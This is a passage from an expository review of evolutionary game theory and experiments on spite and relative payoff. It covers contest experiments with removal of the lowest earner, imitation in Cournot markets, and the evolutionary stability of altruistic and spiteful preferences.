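| Standard deviation, cycles 4–11 | 10.86 | 19.00 |
| Mean payoff per round, all cycles | 99.88 | 96.57 |

The difference in mean investment is modest. It is statistically significant at the 5% level from the fourth cycle onwards, but not over all cycles. Duffy and colleagues chose the fourth cycle because it is the first in which most of the original players should have left. The difference in spread is much larger, with or without the early cycles. About 35% of investments were within 5 of the stable effort when the lowest earner left, compared with under 20% when a random player left.

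A student who invested nothing while the others competed would have kept the full budget of 100. Students therefore lost 3.4 a round by competing in the random treatment and 0.1 in the selection treatment. Both groups earned well below the 106.25 that each student would have earned at the Nash effort.

### Why selection lowered spending

The prediction that selection raises spending assumes that people spend the Nash effort when there is no selection. The students in the random treatment already spent more than even the stable effort, so moving towards 25 meant spending less.

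The removal rule can eliminate a student for investing too little or too much. Investing is profitable only while the four students invest less than 100 in total, so the lowest earner is whoever invested least when the total is below 100 and whoever invested most when it is above. If three students invest 25 each and the fourth invests 40, the fourth loses 5.2 and the others lose 3.3 each. The fourth is removed because the extra investment hurt the others but hurt the fourth more than any of them.

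Selection favours harming rivals only up to a point. Investing 25 instead of 18.75 lowers rivals' payoffs more than the investor's own, so it helps the investor survive. But when rivals invest 25, investing more than that lowers the investor's payoff by more than it lowers theirs on average. A rule that rewards relative success can therefore reduce waste if people were already investing more than 25.

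Duffy and colleagues suggest that overspending in earlier experiments came partly from participants' focus on monetary earnings. This is hard to accept, since people who cared only about their earnings would have spent less. A simpler explanation is that nothing in those experiments removed participants who overspent.

### Newcomers and survivors

Selection could have changed how people played or only which people stayed. Duffy and colleagues compared students who survived at least two replacements with those who didn't. Under selection, the survivors were already closer to the stable effort of 25 in their first cycle. Their investments were 9.0 away from it on average, compared with 18.5 for the other students. In the first two rounds, before there was much time to learn, the distances were 11.1 and 18.9. The survivors were no better at predicting what other players would invest.

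Averaged over both groups, first-cycle investments were about 14.4 away from 25 under selection and 16.0 in the random treatment, so newcomers behaved much the same under either rule. Duffy and colleagues also built a model that predicted survival from first-cycle behaviour under selection, and applied it to the students in the random treatment. Predicted chances of survival were almost identical in the two treatments. This suggests that selection worked mainly by keeping people who had started near 25, which is the sorting Alchian described with his travellers.

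Under selection, the long-lived students moved their investments towards 25 by about 1.3 per round during their first cycle, while the short-lived students moved slightly away from it. The long-lived students tended to move towards the group's average investment when they were earning less than the others, and to keep their investments the same when they were earning more. These changes were small compared with the differences in students' starting investments.

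Under selection, a student's risk of removal at each replacement fell from about 33% in the first two cycles to about 13% afterwards, compared with 25% under random removal. Because newcomers were removed so often, only 43% of students survived two replacements under selection, compared with 57% in the random treatment. But nine students survived from the first cycle to the end under selection, compared with four in the random treatment. Average earnings, excluding the $10 for taking part, were nearly the same ($15.62 under selection and $15.29 in the random treatment), but they were less equal under selection.

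The main differences remained after Duffy and colleagues controlled for gender, grades and several questionnaire answers. People who described themselves as willing to take risks invested more and earned less. Those who described themselves as competitive did not invest significantly more. This does not support the idea that rivalry drove the overspending, though a single question is a crude measure of competitiveness.

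### Investing 25 without spite

The students had a selfish reason to invest the stable effort. They were paid for the last round of each cycle they played in, at one dollar per 20 lab dollars. A student facing three rivals who each invested 25 could gain 9 cents in that round by cutting their own investment to the selfish best reply of 11.6. But they would then have the lowest payoff and lose their place, and with it about $5 for every further cycle. So a student with α = 0 who understood the rules would have stayed close to 25.

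Survivors' investments also fit a fixed rule better than an attempt to maximize relative payoff. A player trying to maximize its lead over its rivals' average payoff would invest about 33 if they invested 10 on average, and only 6.5 if they invested 40. Established students under selection mostly stayed near 25 whatever the others did. Investing 25 makes sense for someone who wants to avoid coming last, because it never earns less than the rivals' average. Duffy and colleagues leave open whether students recognized this or had some other goal.

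With four players and a prize of 100, the stable effort is 25, which is also an equal share of the prize and so an obvious number to choose. This can't explain the difference between the treatments, since the number was just as obvious in both, but it may explain why so many people started near the effort that selection happened to reward. A contest with a prize or number of players that made the stable effort a less obvious choice would be a harder test.

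The experiment also had selection without inheritance. In Schaffer's model, successful strategies leave copies, but here each newcomer came from the same pool of students, regardless of how the survivors had played. Selection could fill the group with people who invested about 25 without making the next newcomer more likely to do so. To learn whether selection favours spiteful people, an experimenter would have to measure α before the contest, perhaps with choices like those Balafoutas and colleagues used, and check whether the survivors had lower values than those who left.

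## Markets and shared resources: imitation and relative profit

A firm that raises its output lowers the price for every seller in its market, which can reduce its rivals' profits more than its own. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer used this to argue that Milton Friedman's defence of profit maximization fails when firms have market power, meaning their output affects the price. A firm that overproduces is less likely to survive than if it maximized its profit, but more likely to survive than its profit-maximizing rivals.

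### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. A firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns (12 − x − y)x. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the firms colluded, each would produce 3 and earn 18.

Now one firm raises its output from 4 to 6. The price falls to 2, so this firm earns 12 and its rival earns 8. The firm has given up 4 in profit to cost its rival 8, and it now earns more than its rival.

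The firm's lead over its rival is

(12 − x − y)(x − y) = (12x − x²) − (12y − y²).

The firm controls only the first bracket, which is largest at x = 6 whatever the rival produces. Selection on relative profit therefore leads both firms to produce 6, where the price is zero and neither earns anything. A firm that produces 6 earns (6 − y)² more than its rival, so it can never earn less.

If each unit cost 1 to make and the price were 13 minus total output, all the profits would be the same and the price would settle at 1. Economists call an outcome in which price equals the cost of one more unit *competitive*, or Walrasian. Here two firms are enough to produce it, although textbooks associate it with many small firms.

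The result depends on which firms selection compares. Suppose many towns have two firms each, and selection compares all N firms. Schaffer's condition then gives harm to the local rival a weight of ρ = 1/(N − 1), and the stable output is 12/(3 − ρ).

| Firms compared | Output of each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 4.15 | 3.69 | 15.3 |
| Infinite | 4 | 4 | 16 |

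Ireland derives the same pattern for any number of firms per market. Adding separate markets moves the price towards the Nash level. Putting the same firms into fewer, larger markets lowers the price, because each firm has more competitors in its own market and a mutant can harm a larger share of the firms it has to beat.

Firms with fixed costs would go bankrupt at the competitive price. If each of the two firms also has to pay 10 to stay open, both lose 10 when each produces 6. Under Ireland's restriction to mutants that at least break even, the stable output is instead 5 each, where the price is 2 and each firm's revenue of 10 just covers its fixed cost. A firm that produced slightly more would get ahead of its rival, but nobody would copy it because it would make a loss. Profits therefore fall no lower than zero. Ireland compares this to a market in which the threat of new entrants keeps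 profits at zero, except that no potential entrants are needed.

### Copying the most profitable firm

Schaffer's condition identifies the stable output but doesn't describe how firms reach it. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, described an imitation process like the one in Sano's contests. When firms have a chance to change their output, they copy whichever output earned the most in the last period, though occasionally a firm picks some other output by mistake.

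Both firms start by producing 4. One produces 5 by mistake, which lowers the price to 3, so it earns 15 and its rival earns 12. The rival sees that 5 was more profitable and copies it, which lowers the price to 2, and each firm then earns only 10. If one of them then produces 6 by mistake, it earns 6 and its rival earns 5, so the rival copies that too and both earn nothing.

When both firms produce 6, mistakes don't spread. A firm that goes back to 5 earns 5 while its rival earns 6, so it returns to 6. In the version where each unit costs 1, a firm that produces 7 loses 7 while its rival loses 6, so it also returns to 6. A single mistake can move the firms from any other common output to the competitive one, but no single mistake can move them away from it. So as mistakes become rarer, the share of time the firms spend at the competitive output approaches 100%.

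These firms copy a larger output because they overlook the resulting fall in price, not because they want to harm each other. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) explains that Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Ana Ania showed in 2005 how this process relates to Schaffer's definition. The competitive output survives mistakes because it is a finite-population ESS.

The result also depends on whom firms copy. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2005) compares Vega-Redondo's model with one by Karl Schlag that predicts Nash behaviour. Vega-Redondo's firms always copy the best performer, while Schlag's become more likely to copy another firm as the difference in payoffs grows. This difference between the models matters less than whom the firms observe. Firms that copy their direct rivals end up at the competitive output, and firms that copy others in the same position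 in separate markets end up at the Nash output. In the example with two firms, a firm that produces 6 against a rival's 4 earns 12, which is more than its rival earns, so the rival has a reason to copy it. A firm in another town that is earning 16 does not.

Small changes to the assumptions can overturn Vega-Redondo's prediction. Apesteguia and colleagues mention that the outcome differs in variants where firms remember more than one period. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) found that the slightest difference in costs also overturns the prediction. Every output level that all firms might share then recurs in the long run, because a firm with lower costs can cut its output a little and still be the most profitable, and others copy it. In their experiments testing this, however, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well.

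### Games with a shared total

The same reasoning applies to other aggregative games, where payoffs depend on a shared total. In a market, that total is output, which determines the price.

Suppose the whole population of n players meets in one game. If the residents play x and a mutant plays y, the total is T = y + (n − 1)x, and the mutant's lead over each resident is

w(y, T) − w(x, T).

When the mutant changes y slightly, it affects its own payoff directly and everyone's payoff through the total. If y is close to x, the change in the total affects the mutant and the residents equally, so only the direct effect changes the mutant's lead. The stable action is therefore the one that a player would choose if it took the total as given.

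For a firm, this means taking the price as given and producing until the price equals the cost of one more unit, which is the textbook definition of competitive behaviour. Ireland credits Possajennikov (2003) with proving that the two coincide in a finite population. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, each unit of effort wins a share of the prize worth V/T and costs 1, so players who took T as given would raise their effort until T equalled V, the full dissipation found earlier.

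*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended Vega-Redondo's result on imitation to a large class of these games, including contests and the use of common resources. Many of these games also satisfy the condition in Leininger's theorem, so in those games a strategy that resists one mutant resists any number of mutants.

Suppose two boats fish the same water. Each boat's catch per hour is 13 fish minus the total hours both boats fish, and each hour costs as much as one fish is worth. The boats' payoffs are then the same as the two firms' profits. In the Nash equilibrium, each boat fishes for 4 hours and together they catch 40 fish. At the stable effort, each fishes for 6 hours and together they catch only 12, just enough to cover their costs.

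### Who gains from the harm

Overproduction in a market harms the rival firms but benefits buyers. If the price is 12 minus total output, buyers value the first unit at about 12 and each further unit a little less. Their gain, the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay, is half the square of total output. When both firms raise their output from 4 to 6, buyers' gain rises from 32 to 72 and the firms' combined profit falls from 32 to zero, so buyers gain 8 more than the firms lose.

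Whether spiteful behaviour is bad for society depends largely on whom it affects besides the players. In the fishery, it leaves everyone worse off, since the boats earn nothing and there are fewer fish to buy. Effort in a contest may also be pure waste. Friedman and colleagues note that economists who call the competitive outcome inefficient in these games count only the players' payoffs, which leaves out buyers.

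Buyers also need any firm that fails to be replaced, which Schaffer's model assumes by holding the number of firms constant. Without a replacement, the surviving firm would be a monopolist. It would produce 6 at a price of 6, and the buyers' gain would drop to 18, less than before the overproduction began.

### When relative and absolute success coincide

In some games, maximizing relative payoff and maximizing one's own payoff lead to the same behaviour. Hehenkamp and colleagues examined this equivalence in *On the equivalence of Nash and evolutionary equilibrium in finite populations* (2010). The simplest case is a game in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

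Suppose two ice-cream sellers on a beach charge the same fixed price, and each of 100 customers goes to the nearer one. If one seller serves q customers, the other serves 100 − q. A seller in a population of N who puts a weight of −ρ on the rival's payoff maximizes

q − ρ(100 − q) = (1 + ρ)q − 100ρ.

This is largest when q is largest, whatever the value of ρ. Both sellers therefore choose the middle of the beach, whatever the population size. A selfish seller already does as much harm to its rival as it can, so selection for relative success doesn't change its choice.

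The prize in a Tullock contest is also fixed, but the players' effort is not. Extra effort uses up resources that no rival gains, so the effort that maximizes a player's own profit differs from the effort that maximizes profit relative to rivals.

The goals also coincide when price competition leaves no profit to destroy. Suppose two shops sell an identical product that costs them 1 per unit, and every customer buys from the cheaper shop. In the Nash equilibrium, both charge 1 and earn nothing. A shop that charged less would attract all the customers and lose money on each sale, while its rival would still earn nothing. A shop that charged more would sell nothing, and both would still earn nothing. Spite would make a difference if these firms chose how much to produce instead of what price to charge.

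### Early market experiments

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, tested whether people in a Cournot market, where a few firms choose their outputs as in the examples above, learn to play the Nash output or reach the competitive output by imitating others. At Humboldt University in Berlin, 120 people played in groups of four for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1. To match the theory, participants had only a two-thirds chance of being allowed to change their output in a given period.

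Total output would be 49.5 if the four firms colluded, 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the competitive price. The five treatments differed in what the participants knew:

| What participants knew about the market | Saw each rival's output and profit | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | No | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs | Yes | 91.6 |
| A general description | Yes | 96.4 |
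| Nothing | No | 93.6 |
| Nothing | Yes | 138.9 |

The first two rows are the clearest test of imitation. All of these participants had a calculator that showed the most profitable reply to any output by the others, but those who could also see each rival's results produced significantly more than those who could not. Participants given a general description of the market and their rivals' results came very close to the competitive output.

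The other two treatments show that high output isn't always due to imitation. Participants who knew nothing about the market or their individual rivals also produced well above the Nash level, after starting very high. Those who knew nothing about the market but saw their rivals' results produced far more than the competitive output and lost money in almost every period. Imitation would have reduced their output, since the smallest producer loses the least when the price is below cost. Huck and colleagues suspected that these participants did not understand the situation.

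Only a minority of participants seemed to be pure imitators. When people had enough information to work out the most profitable reply, most moved at least partly towards it. Huck and colleagues saw no successful collusion in any group. Authorities often allow trade associations to publish only industry totals, because they fear that detailed figures would help firms collude. The researchers took their results to suggest that publishing every firm's output and profit would instead make markets more competitive.

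In *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002) considered three rules that firms might follow in three-firm markets. In theory, copying the most profitable firm leads to the competitive outcome, as in Vega-Redondo's model. Following the firm that sets the best example for the group leads to collusion, and learning to predict the others' outputs leads to the Nash equilibrium. Each of three treatments gave participants the information that suited one of these rules, and the outcomes largely matched the predictions.

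The experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues varied whom participants could observe. Its 162 participants were divided into populations of nine. In each of 60 periods, the computer sorted each population into three groups of three, and each participant chose one of five actions. Participants didn't know the payoffs, which came from a market where the price was 120 minus total output and production cost nothing. The actions corresponded to outputs from 20, the collusive level, to 40, the competitive level, with the Nash output at 30.

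If everyone produces 30, each earns 900. If one participant switches to 36, that participant earns 864 and the two rivals earn 720 each. The participant who switched now earns more than the rivals but less than participants in the other groups, who still earn 900. Imitation should therefore spread the higher output only among people who can observe their own rivals.

Markets were most competitive when participants saw the results of their own group, and least competitive, roughly at the Nash level, when they saw only the results of people in the same role in other groups. When participants saw both, the outcome was in between. Participants were more likely to copy an action the further its payoff exceeded their own, and they copied direct rivals more readily than people in other groups. Since the payoffs were the same in all three treatments, this experiment gives the strongest evidence that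 the choice of comparison group affects how aggressively people compete.

### Long play and collusion

Most earlier experiments of this kind lasted only about 50 periods. Friedman and colleagues ran theirs for 1,200 periods of four seconds each, with 72 students in markets of two or three firms. The students faced new rivals after every 400 periods. They didn't know how outputs determined profits, but they saw everyone's output and profit after each period. The price was 120 divided by total output, and each unit cost 10.

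| | Median output, two firms | Median output, three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |
| Competitive output | 6 | 4 |
| Nash output | 3 | 2.67 |
| Collusive output | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first 50 periods resembled the earlier experiments. Output then fell below the Nash level without settling there, and in markets with two firms it came close to the fully collusive level. Median profit in these two-firm markets rose from 24 in the first 50 periods to 69 in the last 400, almost the maximum.

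At first, participants in markets with three firms tended to move their output about two thirds of the way towards the highest in their group. By the last 50 periods, they ignored the highest output and moved more than halfway towards the average of their two rivals. They also tended to keep changing their output in the same direction if the last change had raised their profit, and to reverse if it had not. When firms move together, joint cuts raise everyone's profit, so the firms keep cutting. If one firm then raises its output, the others soon match it. Participants never learned the most profitable reply to their rivals' outputs, so they were not using a sophisticated strategy.

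Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment with the same main title, repeated the experiment with markets of two and four firms and the price formula from the Berlin study. Average output per firm in the last 400 periods was 29.3 with two firms, below the Nash output of 33. Three of the six pairs colluded, and the other three stayed near the Nash output. With four firms, average output was 22.2, between the Nash output of 19.8 and the competitive output of 24.75, and none of the six markets colluded permanently. The samples are small, but the drift to collusion seems to happen only in markets with very few firms.

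This weakens the policy lesson from the Berlin experiment, because participants who colluded used the same information about rivals that others had used to imitate them. It also goes against the simple prediction that having fewer rivals leads to more harm. Schaffer's firms have fixed outputs and cannot respond to one another, but two people who meet hundreds of times can learn to match each other.

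But Friedman and colleagues paid participants for their own profits, and nobody had to leave for earning less than a rival. Suppose the two firms in the first example collude at 3 each, and one switches to 4. It earns 20 in that period while its rival earns 15. The rival then matches it, and both earn 16 per period from then on. Over ten periods, the firm that switched earns 164 instead of 180, so switching leaves it worse off if it cares only about its own profit. But its rival earns only 159, so if the lower earner had to leave, as in the contest experiment by Duffy and colleagues, the firm that switched would stay.

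## Spite or altruism as a visible commitment

Unlike Schaffer's firms, real competitors often know something about each other's motives and adjust to them, so a reputation for spite or altruism can be an advantage. Bester and Güth (1998) analyzed this effect for altruism in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, and other economists soon extended the analysis to spite.

### The game

Two players choose actions x and y, and the first player's material payoff is

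x(ky + m − x).

Here m is positive, and k plays the same role as in Alger's formula. A player who does more helps the other if k is positive (strategic complements) and harms the other if k is negative (strategic substitutes). The lake game has k = −0.5 and m = 10. The examples below use m = 1, which makes actions a tenth and payoffs a hundredth as large as in the lake game.

As 鵜野 explains in *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a Japanese review of Bester and Güth's paper, the game also fits two firms that have no costs and sell similar but not identical products. If the firms choose quantities, k is negative, because extra output from one firm lowers the price the other can get. If they choose prices, k is positive, because a higher price at one firm sends customers to the other.

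The players come from a large population, meet in random pairs and know each other's weight α. A player who expects the other to choose y does best with

x = (m + k(1 + α)y)/2.

The weight enters as 1 + α because the product kxy is part of both players' payoffs, so a player counts it once for itself and α times for the other.

### From preference to payoff

Suppose k = 0.5 and the players are two shopkeepers who set prices. If both are selfish, each charges 0.667 and earns 0.444. If one instead puts a weight of α = 1/3 on the other's profit, that shopkeeper charges 0.727, because a higher price benefits the other shop. The selfish shopkeeper knows this and raises their price to 0.682 without losing much business. The altruist then earns 0.446 and the selfish shopkeeper earns 0.465.

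The altruist's higher price would have reduced its earnings by 0.0037 if the other shopkeeper had not reacted. The reaction adds 0.0055, so the altruist earns more than selfish shopkeepers who deal with each other. The altruist still earns less than its rival, but in a large population the selfish average stays at 0.444, so altruism spreads.

In the lake (k = −0.5), the neighbour's reaction favoured spite instead. On the scale used here, selfish fishers work at 0.4 and earn 0.160, while a lone spiteful fisher with α = −0.2 earns 0.161. An altruist with α = 0.2 would work less, the neighbour would work more in response, and the altruist would earn 0.159.

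In all these cases, the preference affects the rival's behaviour because the rival expects the player to act on it. The economist Thomas Schelling called dispositions that influence others in this way "strategic".

### The stable weight

To find the preference that resists all others, suppose that every resident has the same weight α. If a resident's opponent raises its action by one unit, the resident changes its own by

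b = k(1 + α)/2.

This is the response slope. A mutant with a different preference can make its own action larger or smaller, but the resident will always answer along this line. When the mutant raises x slightly, its material payoff changes at the rate

(ky + m − 2x) + b × kx.

The expression in brackets is the direct effect of the mutant's own action, and the last term is the effect of the resident's reply. If the residents' weight is stable, this rate must be zero at the residents' current action. Otherwise, some mutant could gain by doing a little more or a little less.

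The residents themselves choose x so that

(ky + m − 2x) + α × ky = 0.

Two residents take the same action, so x = y, and both conditions can hold only if α = b. The stable weight on the rival's payoff is equal to the response slope. Putting α in place of b gives α = k(1 + α)/2, and therefore

α = k/(2 − k).

A player with this weight on its rival's payoff acts as a selfish player would if it moved first and knew how the rival would respond. The player doesn't need to calculate that response, because its spite or altruism leads it to the same action.

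Possajennikov (2000), in *Learning and Evolution in Games and Oligopoly Models*, proved that a mutant with any other weight earns strictly less against these residents when k is between −1 and 1. The results for m = 1 are:

| k | Stable α | Payoff if all are selfish | Payoff at the stable α | Highest equal payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.826 | 1.994 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.444 | 0.469 | 0.5 |
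| −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.167 |
| −0.9 | −0.31 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.132 |

Altruism makes everyone better off than selfishness would, though not as well off as they could be. When k = 0.5, a selfish newcomer earns 0.465 against an altruist, who earns only 0.446, but altruists earn 0.469 with each other. Spite makes everyone worse off than selfishness would, but no individual can earn more by being selfish. When k = −0.5, a selfish newcomer earns 0.1558 against a spiteful resident, while residents earn 0.1563 against each other.

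A spiteful fisher with α = −1/2 could enter the selfish population in the lake but not take it over, because its weight was well past the stable value of −0.2.

Spite stays milder than altruism. As k approaches 1, the stable weight approaches 1, at which a player values both payoffs equally, but as k approaches −1, the weight falls only to −1/3. Because the response slope contains the factor 1 + α, altruistic residents respond more strongly to each other than spiteful residents do. This increases the reward for altruism and reduces the reward for spite.

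Possajennikov suggests that "evolution" among firms could mean adopting the priorities of more profitable firms in other markets. Firms that choose quantities would come to care about market share as well as profit, because a larger share for one firm is a smaller share for its rival. Firms that choose prices would come to care about each other's profit and avoid a price war. When k = 0.5, this altruism raises the price customers pay from 0.667 to 0.75.

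### A range that left out spite

Bester and Güth did not find the spiteful half of this result because their model had no spiteful players. They gave each player a weight between 1/2 and 1 on its own payoff and the remainder on the other's. The ratio of the second weight to the first, α, can therefore only lie between 0 and 1. Francis Edgeworth had called this ratio a coefficient of "effective sympathy" in 1881.

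When k is positive, the stable weight on one's own payoff is (2 − k)/2, which is equivalent to α = k/(2 − k). When k is −0.5, the formula gives a weight of 1.25 on one's own payoff and −0.25 on the other's. These weights are outside the permitted range, within which complete selfishness does best. Bester and Güth therefore concluded that selfishness was the only stable preference under strategic substitutes. The abstract of the 1994 version of *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* presents a choice between altruism and self-interest, depending on the context.

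Their proof is correct for the mutants they considered. When k is negative, a selfish population resists every altruist, but slightly spiteful players can invade it. Any claim that a preference is evolutionarily stable could likewise fail once new kinds of mutants are added.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022) credits two comments in the same journal issue, by Bolle (2000) and Possajennikov, with extending the model to spite. Bolle's title adds "And envy and malevolence?" to that of the original paper, *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*

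The link between complements and altruism, and between substitutes and spite, holds well beyond this payoff formula. The argument that α must equal the response slope requires only a symmetric game with smooth payoffs in which each player's action affects the other. Possajennikov proved that, under some further conditions on the shape of the payoffs, only positive weights can be stable when one player's action increases what the other gains by doing more, and only negative weights can be stable when it reduces that gain. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel, who allowed a broader class of preferences and found that selection does not eliminate departures from self-interest in a wide variety of games.

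### Strong spite among strategic complements

Possajennikov next removed the limits on α and k. When k is above 1, the other player's action affects a player's payoff more than the player's own action does. He concedes this is hard to imagine in a product market, but suggests it could happen in joint work if each person's tasks matter more to the other person than to themselves.

He needed two extra assumptions. First, he allowed negative actions, such as breaking tools instead of working or taking goods off the market instead of selling them. Second, because some pairs of preferences now lead to no equilibrium or to infinitely many, he assigned each of these pairs the limit of the mutant's payoff as the mutant's weight approaches the problematic value.

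If α is unrestricted, α = −(k + 2)/k is a second candidate for stability. In the lake, this is a weight of 3, which makes a fisher so altruistic that it stops fishing. Its neighbour then earns 0.25 whatever the neighbour's preferences are, so all newcomers do equally well against the altruist. But the altruist earns nothing when it meets a selfish neighbour, so it fails the second part of the ESS test.

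The original candidate, k/(2 − k), is stable when −2 ≤ k < 1 (excluding k = 0) and when k > 2. When k is below −2 or between 1 and 2, the candidate is the worst reply to itself, so a mutant gains by moving away from it in either direction.

When k is above 2, the stable weight is below −1, so each player cares more about reducing the other's payoff than about increasing its own, even though the players help each other by doing more. When k = 3, the weight is −3. As k falls towards 2, the weight falls without limit, and the players care about little except reducing each other's payoffs.

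The reason is again the product kxy, which both players receive. A player with α = −3 counts it once as a benefit and three times as a loss, so the player wants to do less when the other does more. The response slope is −3. The actions are complements in material payoffs but substitutes under the players' preferences.

When two spiteful residents meet, each chooses 0.125 and earns 0.156. If a selfish newcomer meets a resident, the newcomer chooses 0.227 and the resident responds with −0.182, which does damage. The newcomer earns 0.052, less than residents earn against each other, so spite survives because residents punish anyone who chooses a higher number than they do.

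This result depends heavily on allowing negative actions. If actions could not go below zero, the spiteful opponent would choose zero. The selfish newcomer would choose 0.5 and earn 0.25, more than the residents earn from each other.

The residents also probably would not reach their equilibrium. If one chose 0.01 more than the equilibrium amount, the other's best reply would be 0.03 too little, and the first would then answer with 0.09 too much. Two people who responded to each other in this way would move further apart each time, so the usual defence of equilibrium play, that people learn quickly, would not apply to them.

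Altruism itself can lower payoffs in such games. At k = 3, the selfish equilibrium has both players choosing −1 and earning 1. If both had α = 1, each would earn −0.125, and if both had α = −0.2, each would earn 10. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* traces such reversals to instability. In a symmetric game, gradually increasing the weight that players put on each other's payoff can't reduce their payoffs if their strategies are stable, but can't increase them if the strategies are definitely unstable. At k = 3, if two selfish players each moved one unit above their equilibrium choice, both would then want to be 1.5 units above it, so the equilibrium is unstable. These cases are mainly useful as a warning against applying the rule about complements and substitutes without checking how strongly the players affect each other.

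### Preferences that nobody can see

As the lake example showed, spite can't invade a large selfish population when preferences are hidden. Selfish players can then also invade populations that had been stable. In the spiteful population where k = −0.5, a selfish newcomer whom others mistake for a resident earns 0.1567, while the residents earn 0.1563. In the altruistic population where k = 0.5, the newcomer charges less than the residents expect and earns 0.473, while they earn 0.469.

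*On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov, 1999) found that only selfishness is stable in this game when preferences are hidden. Players know how common each preference is in the population, but not which one their opponent has. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed more generally in 2001 that evolved preferences lead players away from the Nash equilibrium in material payoffs only if players have information about each other's preferences.

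Bester and Güth recognized this limitation. They expected altruism mainly among people who are not anonymous to each other, such as relatives and close friends. Kin selection also predicts altruism among relatives, because they share genes. In Bester and Güth's model, relatives would be altruistic because they know each other well, even if they shared no genes.

Bester and Güth cited the economist Robert Frank to support the assumption that people can judge strangers too. Frank argued that posture, breathing, tone of voice and facial muscles reveal emotions. DiGiovanni and colleagues rely instead on repeated contact, because under certain conditions players who keep updating their beliefs about each other eventually predict each other correctly.

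However, players have an incentive to mislead. A fisher who seems spiteful but acts selfishly earns 0.1567, the same as one whose selfishness is hidden and more than the fishers who really are spiteful. Visible spite therefore needs signals that are hard to fake, and the model assumes that they exist.

### Mutants that recognize each other

Perfectly visible preferences create a different problem for spite, because a new type of player can recognize its own kind and cooperate only with them. Arthur Robson called this the "secret handshake" in 1990.

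Suppose a few mutants enter the spiteful population with k = −0.5. They are indifferent between all outcomes, so any action is a best reply for them. When they meet a resident, they choose 0.417, as residents do, and earn 0.156. When they meet each other, they choose 0.333 and earn 0.167. Residents earn 0.156 against either type, so the mutants earn more on average and spread.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya generalized this argument in 2007 by allowing every possible preference in games with a finite number of actions. They found that a stable population must be efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. In Bester and Güth's game, selfish populations are inefficient, and so are the altruistic ones, which earn 0.469 at k = 0.5 when they could earn 0.5.

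If such mutants can arise, neither spite nor the limited altruism in the table is stable. But the argument assumes a remarkable mutant that cares about nothing, yet reliably copies strangers and chooses the best joint outcome with its own kind.

### Committing to an action

DiGiovanni and colleagues also consider simpler mutants that always take the same action. In the original model, every player responds rationally to its opponent's preferences, which a spiteful opponent exploits. It cannot exploit these mutants because they do not respond to its preferences.

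In a selfish population at k = −0.5, fishers who always work at 0.4 earn the same 0.160 as the others, because selfish fishers choose 0.4 anyway. A spiteful fisher with α = −0.2 who enters this population earns 0.1607 against a fisher who responds to it but only 0.1596 against one who always works at 0.4. Spite of this strength can therefore invade only if more than about 38% of the population responds.

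Fishers with a fixed level of effort can also enter the spiteful population. A fisher who always works at 0.417 earns exactly what the spiteful residents earn, both against them and against others like itself, so selection does not remove such fishers, and they may become common by chance. If they do, selfish players can invade, because a fisher whose effort never changes can't punish or reward anyone.

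DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that no strategy in this enlarged model is an ESS. Two kinds of population are *neutrally stable*, meaning that no mutant can do better than the residents but some can do equally well. In one, everyone always takes the selfish Nash action. In the other, everyone responds rationally and has a preference that was neutrally stable when all players were rational, such as α = −0.2 in the lake. Spite remains possible, but the model no longer predicts it over selfish behaviour.

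### The cost of complicated strategies

Working out the best reply to each opponent takes more mental effort than always taking the same action, so DiGiovanni and colleagues subtract a small penalty from the payoff of every player who works out best replies. In a single game, the only stable strategy is then to take the selfish Nash action every time, however small the penalty. A fixed action that copies a spiteful population's behaviour would otherwise tie with it, but avoiding the penalty lets the fixed action invade. Some other fixed action then does better still, unless the population is already at the Nash equilibrium.

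The same complexity penalty protects the population from the secret handshake. A mutant that identifies its opponent and chooses between two ways of playing needs a more complicated strategy than one that always works at 0.4. When it meets residents, it can at best match their payoff before the penalty for its extra complexity is subtracted. The selfish population in the lake therefore remains stable at a payoff of 0.160, although its members could earn 0.167.

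A player who faces many different games would need a lot of learning to acquire a separate fixed action for each one, but a single preference can guide behaviour in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that this is why altruism and spite evolve.

A simulation tested the idea with ten players who met in two versions of Bester and Güth's game with different values of k. A player could use a fixed action in each version or apply a single weight α to both. In each of 30 rounds, players usually switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen opponent and occasionally to a random strategy. Each distinct number in a strategy, whether an action or a weight, lowered a player's payoff by 0.001 or 0.002, and responding rationally lowered it by another 0.00001. Although there were only ten players, Hamilton's gain from harming rivals played no part because each player tried to maximize its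 own payoff.

In one set of simulations, players spent half their time in a game with almost no interaction (k = 0.001). When k in the other game was between −0.1 and 0.1, they ended up selfish, except at k = −0.01, where they ended up with a single fixed action. With stronger interaction, they became altruistic if k was positive and spiteful if it was negative.

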